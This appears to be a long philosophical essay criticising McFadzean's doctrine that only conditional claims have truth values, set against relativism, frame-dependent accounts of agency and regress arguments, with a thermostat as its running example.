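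First, what a speaker claims may include a detail, or parameter, that the speaker leaves unstated. If a man in Leeds says "It is raining" and a woman in Lisbon says "It is not raining", they do not contradict each other, because he is talking about Leeds and she is talking about Lisbon. On this treatment, when Ann says that the thermostat wants 20°C and Ben says that it doesn't, Ann means that it does given her model, and Ben means that it doesn't given his. Both are right, and each can accept what the other said. MacFarlane calls this contextualism.

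Second, the speakers may affirm and deny the same claim, while the correctness of each remark depends on the speaker's own circumstances. Some philosophers understand tense this way. They think that "Socrates is sitting" expresses the same claim whenever anyone says it, and that this claim is true at some times and false at others. Someone who asserts it at noon, when Socrates is sitting, is correct, and so is someone who denies it at one o'clock, after he has stood up. By analogy, Ann and Ben are both correct because they speak from different models. Ben can say, a little awkwardly, that Ann's claim is false but that she was not mistaken in making it.

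Third, the correctness of a remark may depend on who is assessing it. Ann's remark is then correct as Ann assesses it and incorrect as Ben assesses it, and there is no further answer to whether it is correct. MacFarlane reserves the name "relativism about truth" for this third view. *Relativism* (MacFarlane 2011) gives the example of Joe, who loves a Vegemite sandwich and calls it tasty. If Joe later comes to hate the taste, then on the relativist view he will be right to consider his earlier belief wrong. Similarly, if Ann adopted Ben's model next year, she would have to take back what she had said about the thermostat.

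| | Unstated parameter | Speaker's circumstances | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Ben deny the claim that Ann makes? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is Ann's remark correct? | Yes | Yes | Yes for Ann, no for Ben |
| Should Ann retract it if she adopts Ben's model? | No | No | Yes |

A theory of truth is not relativist just because it includes a background model. In *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, MacFarlane (2005) imagines an absolutist about beauty who agrees that claims about beauty are true relative to an aesthetic standard, but adds that only the One True Aesthetic Standard ever counts. Fodor could likewise accept McFadzean's schema, Truth(P) = Eval(I, P), and insist that for claims about belief the only correct I is the interpreter whose ascriptions match the representations in the agent's head. The schema is compatible with realism, contextualism and relativism until someone explains which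 interpreter counts.

### What happens to the disagreement

McFadzean's doctrine fits the first kind of dependence best. He holds that only claims of the form "given X, Y" have truth values, and the notes on *The Axionic Commitments* describe unconditional assertions as "ill-typed", a programmer's term for an expression that combines the wrong kinds of thing. On this view, Ann's claim is incomplete until she adds her model. Once she does, Ben can check it by her definition of wanting and find it true. It is true for every other assessor too, so by MacFarlane's definition conditionalism is not relativism about truth.

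Some philosophers use "relativism" more broadly. Wright (2008), in *Relativism about Truth Itself*, describes a "proto- or ground-level relativism", the view that whether a description fits a thing depends on a further parameter that isn't explicit in the sentence. McFadzean is a mild relativist in this sense, and his denial of relativism is partly terminological.

One of McFadzean's formulations is harder to classify. *Sequence 5* glosses the schema as "Change the interpreter, change the meaning." If the interpreter is whoever assesses Ann's remark, then what she said depends on who is assessing it. MacFarlane calls this content relativism and finds it hard to believe. In his example, Yum calls liquorice tasty and Yuk hates it. If Yuk told Yum that she had asserted that liquorice was pleasing to Yuk, she would deny it, and people would ordinarily take her word for what she had said. Likewise,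 Ben can't turn Ann's remark into a remark about his own model by interpreting it in his own terms. McFadzean should therefore say that the relevant interpreter is the one the speaker relies on.

This saves conditionalism from relativism, but Ann and Ben no longer contradict each other. MacFarlane uses the word "local" to show how people talk when a word's application really does depend on context. Abe, who lives in Anchorage, says that Sarah's favourite bar is a local bar. Sam, who lives in Savannah, can reply, "I agree, but it isn't local to me." It would be odd for him to say, "I disagree, though it may be local to you." People who dislike a food, however, reject the claim that it is tasty rather than agreeing and adding that it isn't tasty to them. MacFarlane takes this as evidence against contextualism about taste. Ben's "No, it doesn't" is more like a reply about taste than Sam's reply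 about the bar.

A conditionalist could say that Ben is objecting to Ann's use of the word "wants". MacFarlane considers a similar reply about taste and calls it special pleading, because a speaker can reject what somebody asserted as well as the words they used. The reply is more plausible for thermostats. When asked whether a thermostat wants anything, people often answer that it depends what you mean by "wants". Few people would give that kind of answer when asked whether liquorice is tasty.

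Alternatively, Ann might have been relying on a model she thought she shared with Ben, in which case he would be rejecting exactly what she said. She should then withdraw the remark as soon as she learns that he uses a different model, but she might well stand by it. MacFarlane makes the same point against the idea that "tasty" means tasty to everyone in the conversation.

The loss matters more when people disagree about something important. According to the Axio Archive Study's summary of his reply to Rome, McFadzean expands "Slavery is wrong" into a conditional: given that we value agency, autonomy and flourishing, slavery violates those values. He thinks this is stronger because it makes the grounds explicit and open to debate. But a slave owner who cares nothing for other people's autonomy can accept the conditional and keep his slaves, so the two sides still disagree about what to value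 but no longer about whether the sentence is true.

McFadzean complains that relativism refutes itself and that it leaves people unable to criticise other cultures. The second complaint applies less to MacFarlane's relativism than to McFadzean's own conditionalism, because MacFarlane's view lets people with different standards contradict each other.

When two people disagree about an agent, a conditionalist can often locate the disagreement in their predictions. Dennett's interpreters of Ella sometimes make opposite predictions about what she will do. Each can accept that the other's account of her desires is correct given the other's model, but they describe her behaviour in the same terms, so they can't both be right about it. Ann and Ben have no dispute of this kind, so it matters very little that their claims no longer contradict each other.

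### Agency relative to a reference frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a conclusion close to McFadzean's without a general theory of truth. Under their definition of agency, which comes largely from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They define a reference frame as the set of commitments an observer needs to decide whether a system meets these four conditions, and they argue for each condition separately that it requires such a frame.

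The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which an observer can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. An observer can likewise draw the boundary of a learning program around a whole neural network or only its last few layers. The best policy for the program can depend on where the boundary lies.

**Source of action.** A bird that flaps its wings is the source of its own movement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. Kenton and colleagues (2023) developed a formal method for finding agents in a causal model. Abel and colleagues point out that the result depends on which variables the observer includes, so the same situation may contain an agent under one choice of variables but not under another.

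An observer can describe any system with outputs as pursuing a goal. The observer could say that a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20° whatever its input has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ng and Russell's zero reward is a formal example, since it fits any behaviour. To separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, an observer needs a further criterion, such as how useful it is to ascribe the goal.

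Suppose a system follows a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs. The system is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires a change in the rule itself.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a precise definition of frames for later work.

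Abel and colleagues' four arguments are not equally strong. Changing the boundary changes which system the observer is talking about, so it is no surprise that a person with a stick can do things that the person alone cannot. They anticipate this objection and say that their case does not rest on the boundary alone. The argument about adaptation relies on two senses of the word. Once someone separates them, everyone can agree that an ordinary thermostat responds to temperature and doesn't change its rule. The argument about goals is the most convincing, because observers who know exactly how a system works may still have no agreed way to decide which goals are meaningful.

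In MacFarlane's terms, all of this is dependence on an unstated parameter. "The thermostat is an agent" leaves out the frame, much as "It is raining" leaves out the place. Once an observer has specified the frame, everyone should get the same answer. Having to choose a frame doesn't make the choice "arbitrary", as Abel and colleagues call it. A map-maker has to choose a scale, but has good reason to choose one that shows footpaths if the map is for hikers. Abel and colleagues seem to recognise this when they suggest that predictive power might be a principle for choosing between frames.

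#### An objection from inside the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They want agency to be an objective feature of a system because outward behaviour can mislead people into assigning moral responsibility to machines that only imitate agents.

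Abel and colleagues could reply that a relation to a frame can be objective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and about 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures are objective. Each verdict on whether a system is an agent likewise depends on a frame, but the complete list of verdicts, one for each frame, does not. If a rock and a thermostat get different verdicts in even one frame, there is a real difference between them.

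This answers the charge that agency would be only a matter of perspective, but it doesn't give Kagan and colleagues what they need. Speeds convert between frames by a rule, as temperatures do between scales, but nobody has such a rule for verdicts about agency. An endless list of verdicts is little help to someone who must decide how to treat a particular machine.

A second reply is that Kagan and colleagues' own measure needs a frame. They sort systems into three classes by how they process information.

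- A Class I system has no memory, and apart from noise, someone who knows how it works can recover its input from its output.
- A Class II system can transform its input irreversibly and can have a memory, but the rule it follows stays the same.
- In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of the system's own activity.

They propose that being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for genuine agency. They put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II. This is puzzling, because "bang-bang" is the engineering term for on/off control. They may mean thermostats that switch on at one temperature and off at a higher one, which need a memory of whether they are on or off when the temperature is between the two.

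But even a thermostat without memory can belong to either class, depending on whether its boundary includes the sensor. If the sensor is inside the boundary, the input is the temperature of the room. An observer who sees that the heating is on can't tell whether the room is at 16 or 18°C, so the transformation is irreversible and the thermostat is in Class II. If the sensor is outside, the input is its reading of "cold" or "warm". The heating is on exactly when the reading is "cold", so an observer can recover the input and the thermostat is in Class I.

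The line between Class II and Class III can also depend on the observer's frame. If a sea slug's siphon is touched repeatedly, the slug gradually stops pulling in its gill. An observer who treats the strength of its nerve connections as part of the rule it follows will say that the rule changes, while one who treats that strength as a kind of memory will say that the slug follows a fixed rule for updating its memory and responding to touch. Kagan and colleagues could answer that the first description is more natural because connections change slowly and signals travel fast. That is a good reason to prefer one frame, but it doesn't show that they can do without a frame.

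Their objection is still a good reason to be careful with the word "arbitrary". If any frame were as good as any other, a judgment about whether the machine is an agent would depend more on the observer than on the machine.

### Standards for background models

The objector's fourth step therefore depends on whether there are good reasons to prefer some background models to others. Those reasons need not show that exactly one model is true. *Frames in context*, a forum essay, makes a similar point about frames, which it defines broadly to include ways of thinking about the world. According to the essay, frames are not simply true or false, and they can overlap, so it makes no sense to divide probabilities among them as if only one could be right. But people can still judge frames partly by what they predict.

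#### Prediction in new situations

Dennett's standard of predictive success gives observers an objective reason to prefer some models to others, but a good record is not enough to single out one model. Suppose a thermostat has kept a room at 20°C from January to March. One observer says it wants the room at 20°C. Another says it wants the room at 20°C until the end of March and at 15°C after that. Both models fit every observation so far, but they make different predictions for April. If an observer opens the case and finds a timer set for 1 April, they have a reason to prefer the second model that the three months of observations could not give them.

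Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises this problem for people who define agency by the success of the intentional stance. Shah accepts the definition as an account of the human concept of agency, but doesn't think it supports forecasts about what AI systems will do in circumstances nobody has observed. Even if a system has behaved as though it had a goal in every test so far, a forecast that it will do the same when pursuing that goal would lead to human extinction needs other evidence, such as how the system works inside or what sorts of systems its training tends to produce.

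A defender of the intentional stance replied that observers can demand an intentional model that will also work in new situations, but agreed that choosing one requires further assumptions about how the system works. So both sides accept that past success alone doesn't justify the forecast. An observer may need a functional description to decide which intentional description to trust, as in the example of the thermostat with a timer.

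#### Compression

In *The Nature of Beliefs*, McFadzean describes a belief as a kind of compression, a simplified model that guides behaviour under uncertainty. As with Dennett's frames of dots, an observer can compare models by adding the length of each one to the length of a list of its mistakes, and prefer the model with the smaller total.

Suppose someone records for 1,000 hours whether a thermostat has the heating on. The model "It wants the room at 20°C" takes 50 bits to write down and gets 10 of the hours wrong. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 hours out of 1,000, so it takes about 78 bits to specify which ones, for a total of 128. A second model adds that the thermostat mistakes a draught from the window for a cold room. It takes 80 bits and gets only 2 hours wrong, which take 19 more bits to specify, for a total of 99. The second model is better because its total is lower.

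The ranking may have been different earlier. If the simple model made one mistake in the first 100 hours and the other model made none, their totals were about 57 and 80 bits respectively, and an observer should then have preferred the simple one. A good standard should work this way, because observers then have to wait for evidence before they ascribe more complicated thoughts. But compression still does not help to choose between the rational and anti-rational accounts of the tea drinker.

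#### Consistency over time

An observer can fit any record of temperatures by changing the thermostat's supposed goal to match each day's temperature, such as 20°C on Monday, 23°C on a sunny Tuesday and 17°C on Wednesday, when the boiler was broken. A better model ascribes one goal all week and explains the deviations from it by the sun and the broken boiler. The ascribed goal should change only for a reason that the model specifies in advance, such as someone turning the dial.

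A model can also be stable because it is uninformative. A model on which the thermostat doesn't care about anything never needs revision. The same problem affects McFadzean's preferred standard for beliefs, which is calibration, or how well their predictions match what happens. Forecasters usually call someone well calibrated if events they give a 40 per cent chance happen 40 per cent of the time. Suppose the heating is on for 40 per cent of the winter. An observer who says every hour that there is a 40 per cent chance of its being on is perfectly calibrated, but knows nothing about how it responds to the cold. An observer who can predict the hours when it will be on has a better model, so the standard must also require forecasts to be informative.

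#### Agreement across models

Ann and Ben disagree about whether the thermostat wants anything, but both expect the switch to close when the room cools below 20°C. A claim that holds on many models is less likely to reflect a peculiarity of one of them.

This standard works better for ranking claims than for ranking models. It also depends on the other standards, because observers must first exclude absurd models, as they had to exclude trivial interpretations of the coin counter. The models also need to be independent of each other, because if ten observers learned their psychology from the same textbook, their agreement does not provide ten separate reasons to believe its claims.

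#### Purpose

The four standards can favour different models. A short model that is usually right may be best for someone who wants to know whether the heating will be on tonight, but an engineer looking for a fault needs a longer one that covers rare events. In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders made this kind of choice explicit. They called a set of variables an observer attends to a level of abstraction, and held that something is an agent at a given level if it interacts with its surroundings, can act without an external prompt, and can change the rules by which it acts.

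Floridi and Sanders give the example of a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Someone who only watches a series of games sees it change how it plays, so it can count as an agent at that level. If the observer can also see the program, the machine follows the same learning rule throughout, and at that level it doesn't adapt. They thought that observers should state which level they are using and choose it to suit their purpose. This makes the unstated parameter explicit, as McFadzean recommends, but Floridi and Sanders apply it to agency without concluding that every truth is conditional.

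*Sequence 5* uses the map of the London Underground to illustrate McFadzean's own view that a model's adequacy depends on its purpose. The map preserves the connections between stations and leaves out other details, so it is excellent for deciding where to change trains but poor for deciding whether to walk. Which map is better depends on what the traveller wants to do, but once the traveller has decided, wishing a map were better does not make it so. The same is true of background models. "Ann's model is better" is incomplete, while "Ann's model predicts tonight's heating better than Carol's" can be true or false for everybody.

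### McFadzean's answer to the charge

McFadzean also appeals to standards to distinguish his view from relativism. According to an AI-written summary of his position in the Axio Archive Study, conditionalism has strict criteria that depend on a framework, while relativism has no criteria and "anything goes". The main criterion in the summary is coherence, and whatever survives reinterpretation counts as true.

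This is a poor account of relativism. MacFarlane, who defends relativism about some claims, says he still believes in an objective world that science can investigate. On his view of taste, whether a sandwich is tasty as Joe assesses it depends on the sandwich and on what Joe likes. If Joe can't stand Vegemite, he can't make a Vegemite sandwich tasty by declaring that it is. Relativism can have standards, so having standards doesn't distinguish conditionalism from it. McFadzean's other defence, that specifying the interpreter fixes the answer, is better.

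The criterion is also difficult to apply to agents. "The thermostat wants 20°C" is true on Ann's model and false on Ben's, so it does not survive reinterpretation. If only claims that survive are true, then this claim is not true, although by the dependence thesis it is true given Ann's model. McFadzean could apply the test to the whole conditional, "Given Ann's model, the thermostat wants 20°C." This survives the change to Ben's model, but so does "Given that thermostats want to see Paris, this one does." The test therefore excludes too many ordinary attributions and too few conditional ones.

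Something besides coherence has to exclude the wish to see Paris, and *Sequence 5* offers correspondence to the world. It holds that coherence is necessary but not sufficient for truth, since a perfectly coherent view of the world can still be false if it corresponds to nothing outside itself, and that the way to find out is to expose the view to correction by the world. The *Axio Archive Study* summary, by contrast, says that coherence replaces correspondence as the test of validity. *Sequence 5* suggests that the two accounts might be compatible, because people cannot check correspondence directly and so use coherence as an indirect test of it.

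On that reading, McFadzean can reject the objector's fourth step, at least for models that serve the same purpose. A background model is better when it fits what the agent does and would do in new situations, and no observer can choose how the agent behaves. But this answer works only if correspondence with the world remains part of what makes a claim true.

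## Self-reference, regress and the step from conditional to plain truth

If correspondence with the world helps to make a claim about an agent true, some claims may be true without any "given". McFadzean's general doctrine rules this out, because under it only claims of the form "given X, Y" can be true or false. But the doctrine is itself a claim without a "given", so it seems to be an exception to itself.

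### Plato's argument against Protagoras

Plato raised an objection of this kind in the *Theaetetus*. Protagoras had taught that man is the measure of all things, which Socrates takes to mean that things are for each person as they appear to that person. If a wind feels cold to one person and not to another, it is cold for the first and not cold for the second. Socrates points out that most people think Protagoras is wrong. Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, sets out what Socrates seems to argue next:

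1. Every judgement is true.
2. Somebody judges that step 1 is false.
3. So it is true that step 1 is false.
4. So step 1 is false.

This argument is valid, but Protagoras held only that every judgement is true *for the person who makes it*. With that qualification, the conclusion is that his doctrine is false for his opponents, which he can accept while the doctrine remains true for him. Plato may have seen that Protagoras had more to say, since he has Socrates imagine Protagoras poking his head out of the ground, showing that they have all been talking nonsense, and running off.

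Scholars disagree about whether Plato left the words out by mistake. *Reading the περιτροπή* (Chappell 2006) criticises both the reading on which he did and Myles Burnyeat's, on which Protagoras says that everyone lives in a private world of truths but has to admit that no one does. Erginel thinks Plato's argument works even if the doctrine is only relatively true, because relativism then either refutes itself or otherwise breaks the rules of rational discussion. It might break them because, if Protagoras claims only that his doctrine is true for him, his listeners learn something about him but get no reason to change their minds.

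McFadzean uses a short version of Plato's argument in his reply to Rome. According to the Axio Archive Study, he says that "all truth is relative" is an absolute claim and so contradicts itself. Does the same argument work against "all truth is conditional"?

McFadzean contradicts himself if he asserts, without conditions, that only conditional claims have truth values. He can avoid the contradiction by saying "Given X, only conditional claims have truth values", which has the form he requires. But a relativist can make the same kind of reply, by saying that relativism is true relative to some standard. McFadzean can't consistently accept the first reply and reject the second, so he loses his quickest argument against relativism, that it contradicts itself.

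McFadzean also has to say what X is. The obvious candidate is his premise that nothing is true without an interpreter. An absolutist can accept that this premise would make all truth conditional, and then reject the premise. He argues for it on the grounds that nobody can *judge* a claim true without interpreting it, but a thermometer in an empty house may read 16°C correctly even if nobody ever looks at it. A sentence needs a language to have a meaning, but once it has one, it may be true without further interpretation.

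Axio Archive Study's *Entangled Truths* (2025) suggests another reply, though its notes leave the question of self-reference open. There McFadzean replaces the contrast between necessary and contingent truths with degrees of stability. Mathematics is very stable because people have settled its conventions, while claims about the weather are fragile. Perhaps, then, the doctrine is an extremely stable conditional. But a claim can be stable because nobody has thought of a good objection, and an absolutist could say that absolutism has been stable for much longer.

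### Accepting the framework

McFadzean could also appeal to his later position that conditionalism is a presupposition for those who accept his framework. Axio Archive Study's *Axionic Commitments* (2025) lists it as one of ten presuppositions, along with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and the view that values are relative to agents.

This reply is consistent. Someone can decline to play chess without refuting the rule that bishops move diagonally. But that rule doesn't apply to draughts, and McFadzean wanted conclusions that apply to everyone's claims. If conditionalism holds only for those who accept it, Rome can go on believing in absolute truth without making a mistake. Fodor doesn't accept conditionalism, so it no longer implies that his claim that Ella believes it is raining depends on a background model. McFadzean also has to give up his May 2025 argument that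 unconditional truth is incoherent, since it was directed at people who did not already agree with him.

The reply also fits badly with his theory of rationality. *Sequence 5* reports that he accepts William Warren Bartley's pancritical rationalism, which holds that every position, including itself, must be open to criticism. A framework that treats all outside criticism as irrelevant is much less open to criticism than pancritical rationalism requires.

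In November 2025 McFadzean described an exchange that he called a proof of conditionalism. According to Axio Archive Study's *Reflexive Coherence* (2025), Google's language model Gemini had called one of his essays internally coherent but speculative. McFadzean and ChatGPT replied that this was a category error, because the essay claimed only what was true given its premises, and Gemini accepted the reply. McFadzean presented the exchange as a case of his framework absorbing outside criticism, and proposed testing philosophical systems by whether they can do this without collapsing.

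The exchange with Gemini is very weak evidence, because Gemini conceded only that a conclusion can follow from premises, which absolutists also believe. The essay says that Gemini worked out the logic of conditionalism without prior instruction, but it also says that two systems shared conditional validity "once explained". Astrology would also do well on the proposed test, because an astrologer can explain any failed prediction by the influence of another planet.

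### A condition for every condition

Let P be "the thermostat believes the room is cold", and let M be a background model according to which a device believes this whenever it calls for heat. McFadzean says that P has no truth value until someone supplies M, because interpreting P requires something outside it. But interpreting "given M, P" also requires something outside it, because an interpreter has to know what "given" means and how to apply a general rule to one device. If M₂ contains that knowledge, the full claim is "given M₂, given M, P", which needs an M₃, and so on.

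Some regresses are harmless. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, and true that this is true, but the rain doesn't depend on the later truths. In McFadzean's regress, however, each claim gets its truth value from the next. Suppose everyone in a street has to borrow sugar from the house next door. If nobody ever bought any, nobody has any, however long the street is. According to the notes on *Truth Machines*, he accepts the regress, and truth is "locally consistent but globally ungrounded". This describes the regress but doesn't explain how any claim in it gets a truth value.

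The conditionalist could answer that "given M, P" already has the right form and so needs no further condition. This would stop the regress. But if "given M, P" can be true without anyone stating what is needed to interpret it, it is hard to see why P can't be true in the same way.

Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) suggests a better way to stop the regress. The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. He asks Achilles to make him accept (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles persuades him to add (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees but asks why he should accept Z given A, B and C, so Achilles has to add (D). Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted over a thousand steps. Lander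 University's *A Commentary on "Achilles and the Tortoise"* explains that a rule of inference can't be treated as a premise, because using that premise would require another rule.

Likewise, an observer who holds M and sees the thermostat calling for heat must at some point just ascribe the belief. Adding "apply M to this device" to the list of conditions doesn't help the observer do that. A background model must therefore be partly a way of proceeding that an observer can follow without stating it. This supports McFadzean's claim that people rely on unstated conditions, but it also means that not everything an interpreter relies on can be written as a condition after the word "given".

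It also causes trouble for his account of logic. He holds that the law of non-contradiction is true only given classical logic. In "Truth by Convention" (1936), Quine objected to the similar view that people make logical truths true by adopting conventions. There are infinitely many logical truths, so the conventions have to be general. Deriving a particular truth from a general convention then requires the logic that the conventions were supposed to create. Quine considered the reply that people follow the conventions before they state them. He found this plausible, but wondered what calling logic conventional then added to saying that people firmly accept it.

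The qualifier "given classical logic" is informative when there is a real alternative. Intuitionists, for example, do not accept that every statement is either true or false. The qualifier adds much less to the step from "if M, then P" and M to P, because applying a written list of logical rules already requires reasoning this way.

McFadzean addresses a related regress about goals, whose meaning he thinks shifts as an agent learns. In *I.4 — Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation* (2025), written with ChatGPT 5.2, he adds that the meaning may never settle even if the agent's predictions do, because two models can predict equally well and still divide the world differently. He proposes constraining how the agent's interpretations may change. He answers the question of who interprets the constraints by comparing them to conservation laws, which restrict changes without specifying an outcome.

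But someone still has to decide whether a particular change is allowed. Suppose a heating controller replaces its concept of temperature with one that also accounts for humidity. Whether "keep the room warm" still means the same thing depends on what "warm" in the old model corresponds to in the new one, and that correspondence needs interpreting. The comparison with physics also weakens his position, because conservation of energy limits what a boiler can do however anyone interprets it, so a constraint of that kind would be a plain truth about the agent.

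#### Boghossian's dilemma

Paul Boghossian gave the regress a sharper form in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). He found the traditional self-refutation argument unconvincing and asked instead what facts would remain if every fact were relative to a theory. The relativist replaces "There were dinosaurs" with "According to a theory that we accept, there were dinosaurs." Boghossian then asks whether it is plainly true that we accept that theory.

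If it is absolutely true that we accept a particular theory, then there are some absolute truths, and it would be strange for there to be absolute truths about what people accept but none about dinosaurs. If it is not absolutely true, the relativist can say only that, according to a theory we accept, we accept a theory according to which there were dinosaurs. That claim must also be relativized to a theory we accept, and so on without end, so the only facts left are infinitely long ones that nobody could express or understand.

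The dilemma is particularly awkward for a view about agents. "Ann interprets the thermostat with model M" ascribes a state of mind to Ann, so by the dependence thesis it is true only given somebody's background model of Ann. The claim that this person uses that model is likewise true only given a background model of that person. The observers McFadzean uses to account for beliefs must therefore be interpreted themselves.

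He can avoid this by leaving the observers out. "If M, then P" doesn't imply that anybody accepts M, any more than "If the bridge collapses, the road will close" implies that anybody expects it to collapse. A background model is then just a set of assumptions, and what follows from those assumptions doesn't depend on who holds them. But then it is plainly true that P follows from M, so at least one kind of truth depends on no further model.

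### Getting rid of the "if"

People usually want to know whether M holds so that they can drop it as a condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) describes modus ponens, the inference from "if A, B" and A to B, as a basic rule. An engineer who knows that the heating is on if the switch is closed, and sees that it is closed, concludes that the heating is on.

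The conditionalist can either accept or deny that some background model M is plainly true. If M is plainly true, then since "if M, then P" is also true, P follows, and it is plainly true that the thermostat believes the room is cold. If no background model is ever plainly true, nobody can draw this conclusion or establish anything else about any agent. We could know only what follows from treating the thermostat as a believer and what follows from not doing so.

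McFadzean's reply to Rome contains a possible compromise. The Axio Archive Study reports that people treat shared frameworks such as logic, science and human rights as absolute in practice, but that these frameworks remain conditional when people reflect on them. So people may infer P in practice and put the "given M" back when they discuss philosophy. This is a sensible description of how people talk, but it leaves open whether P is true when the engineer says it. If P is true, then some claims without a "given" are true. If P is only convenient to treat as true, the engineer has still not established it.

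The conditionalist cannot avoid the problem by appealing to degrees of confidence. *Conditionalism* says that the doctrine fits well with Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an observer is 30 per cent confident that the heating is on, and 90 per cent confident that it is on *given* that the switch is closed. She looks and sees that the switch is closed. By the Bayesian rule, she should now be 90 per cent confident, unconditionally, that the heating is on. If she could still say only that she was 90 per cent confident given a closed switch, looking would have made no difference, because she could have said that before she looked.

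### Three meanings of "if M, then P"

How bad this is depends on what "if" means.

In elementary logic, "if M, then P" is usually read as a material conditional, which is false when M is true and P is false, and true in every other case. Every material conditional with a false condition is therefore true. "If thermostats are mammals, this one believes that the room is cold" is true, and so is "If thermostats are mammals, this one believes that the room is warm."

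Reading the conditional as material would ruin even good accounts of agents, because most of them idealise. An observer who follows Dennett's advice begins by assuming that people never believe a contradiction, which is false. "If people never believe contradictions, Ella believes she is a teapot" is then true. Conditionals also become too hard to deny. To deny "If thermostats have minds, this one wants to see Paris", an objector would have to assert that thermostats do have minds and that this one doesn't want to see Paris.

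The philosopher H. P. Grice defended the material conditional by distinguishing what is true from what it is reasonable to say. Someone who knows that John is in the pub would mislead people by saying "If he's not in the pub, he's in the library", but according to Grice the sentence would still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the problem concerns belief as well as conversation, because someone who thinks John is in the pub can reasonably disbelieve that sentence.

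McFadzean has a further reason to avoid this reading. A material conditional gets its truth value from those of its two parts. But he says that only conditionals have truth values, so M and P would have to be conditionals, and so would their parts, and so on without end.

With strict implication, "if M, then P" means that P is true in every possible circumstance in which M is true. A condition that merely happens to be false no longer makes the conditional true, although an impossible one still does. But very few claims about agents meet this standard. Let M be Ann's definition, on which a system wants whatever it reliably acts to restore. M does not strictly imply that this thermostat wants 20°C, because in some possible circumstances its switch is stuck or its dial is set to 15. To make the implication hold, Ann has to add to M that the switch works, that the dial is at 20, and that the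 thermostat reliably acts to restore the temperature on the dial. The condition then includes everything she knows about the device, and the strict implication does not establish whether that condition is true.

On a less demanding variant of strict implication, a conditional only has to hold in the circumstances as they are. Bradley, in *Conditionals*, uses the example "If I take a walk, I'll get wet," which is true when the weather is bad but false when it is good. This variant is closer to what people mean, and it would make "If Ann's definition is right, this thermostat wants 20°C" true as long as the thermostat works. But then the weather, or the state of the switch, helps to make the conditional true without appearing after the "if". A conditionalist would have to explain why that fact needs no condition of its own.

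The third reading gives up "if" and says that P is true *in* M. *Truth Machines* draws on Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, on which a sentence is true under an interpretation when it holds in the corresponding model. (The notes write this as I ⊢ P. In logic that symbol normally means that P can be proved from I, while I ⊨ P means that P is true in I. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which the essay also discusses, concerns sentences that are true in the standard model of arithmetic but can't be proved from a given set of axioms.)

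Truth in a model is a relation, like being north of something. "Leeds is north" is incomplete until we add a reference point, such as "of London", and then it needs no other. For the thermostat with two states, "when it is off, it believes the room is at exactly 22°C" was true under the smallest regulating set and false under the other two. That comparison holds for everyone, including people who think thermostats believe nothing.

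Wright observes that calling a thing absolutely useless means it is useless for every purpose, not that it is useless without reference to any purpose. Similarly, an absolutely true claim about an agent would be one that is true in every admissible model. The claim "The coin counter expects heads more than it did before the last toss" came close to meeting this standard.

This reading also deals with detachment. "11 is even" is true in base three, but nobody drops the base and concludes that 11 is simply even. Neither a base nor Ann's definition of "wants" is a premise that might turn out to be false. But once an observer has confirmed a factual assumption, such as that the wire to the boiler is intact, they can state the conclusion without it.

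So the third reading preserves most of the view. It keeps the dependence thesis about agents, because the same sentence can be true in one background model and false in another. It also avoids a regress, doesn't require anyone to assert M, and doesn't make claims true just because their conditions are false. McFadzean does have to give up the general doctrine, since "P is true in M" is not a conditional and is either true or false without a further model, but this loss matters little to someone interested in agents.

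### Coherence and correspondence

What is true of an agent in a model still depends on the agent. For example, whether the thermostat wants 20°C on Ann's definition depends on what the thermostat does. McFadzean's essays give incompatible accounts of how truth in a model depends on the world.

Axio Archive Study's *The Three Levels of Truth* summarises an essay that gives three theories of truth different roles. People pursue truth because accurate beliefs help them act successfully. Beliefs are accurate when they correspond to reality, and people test this indirectly by checking for coherence, meaning consistency and power to explain. In medicine, for example, the purpose is health, theories have to match how the body works, and doctors test them with trials and peer review.

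On this account, the statement at the head of *Sequence 5* that "coherence replaces correspondence as the test of validity" need not conflict with correspondence as the foundation of truth. Philosophers often combine the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* says that modern defenders of coherence typically offer it as a theory of justification, and either favour correspondence as a theory of truth or take truth for granted. Stern (2004), in *Coherence as a Test for Truth*, distinguishes another role for coherence, as a criterion for finding out what is true, and neither role implies that truth consists in coherence.

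*Truth Machines* does seem to imply that. According to the notes on it, truth is a coherent mapping within an interpretive framework, not a match between propositions and reality. This is much closer to the theory described in the encyclopedia's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, on which a proposition is true because it fits together with a specified set of propositions. We can't reconcile this view with the three levels by distinguishing truth from the test for it.

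McFadzean's rule for such cases, set out in Axio Archive Study's *Policy on Precedence and Contradictions* (2025), is that later posts supersede earlier ones, though replacing a post marked as foundational requires an explicit statement. *Truth Machines* is the later of the two essays, so the rule appears to favour coherence. But the meaning of "coherence" then changed again. According to Axio Archive Study's *The Shape of Coherence* (2026), it now fundamentally means that a pattern keeps its identity as it changes, and logical consistency is just one application of this. A thermostat could be coherent in that sense even if everything people said about it were false.

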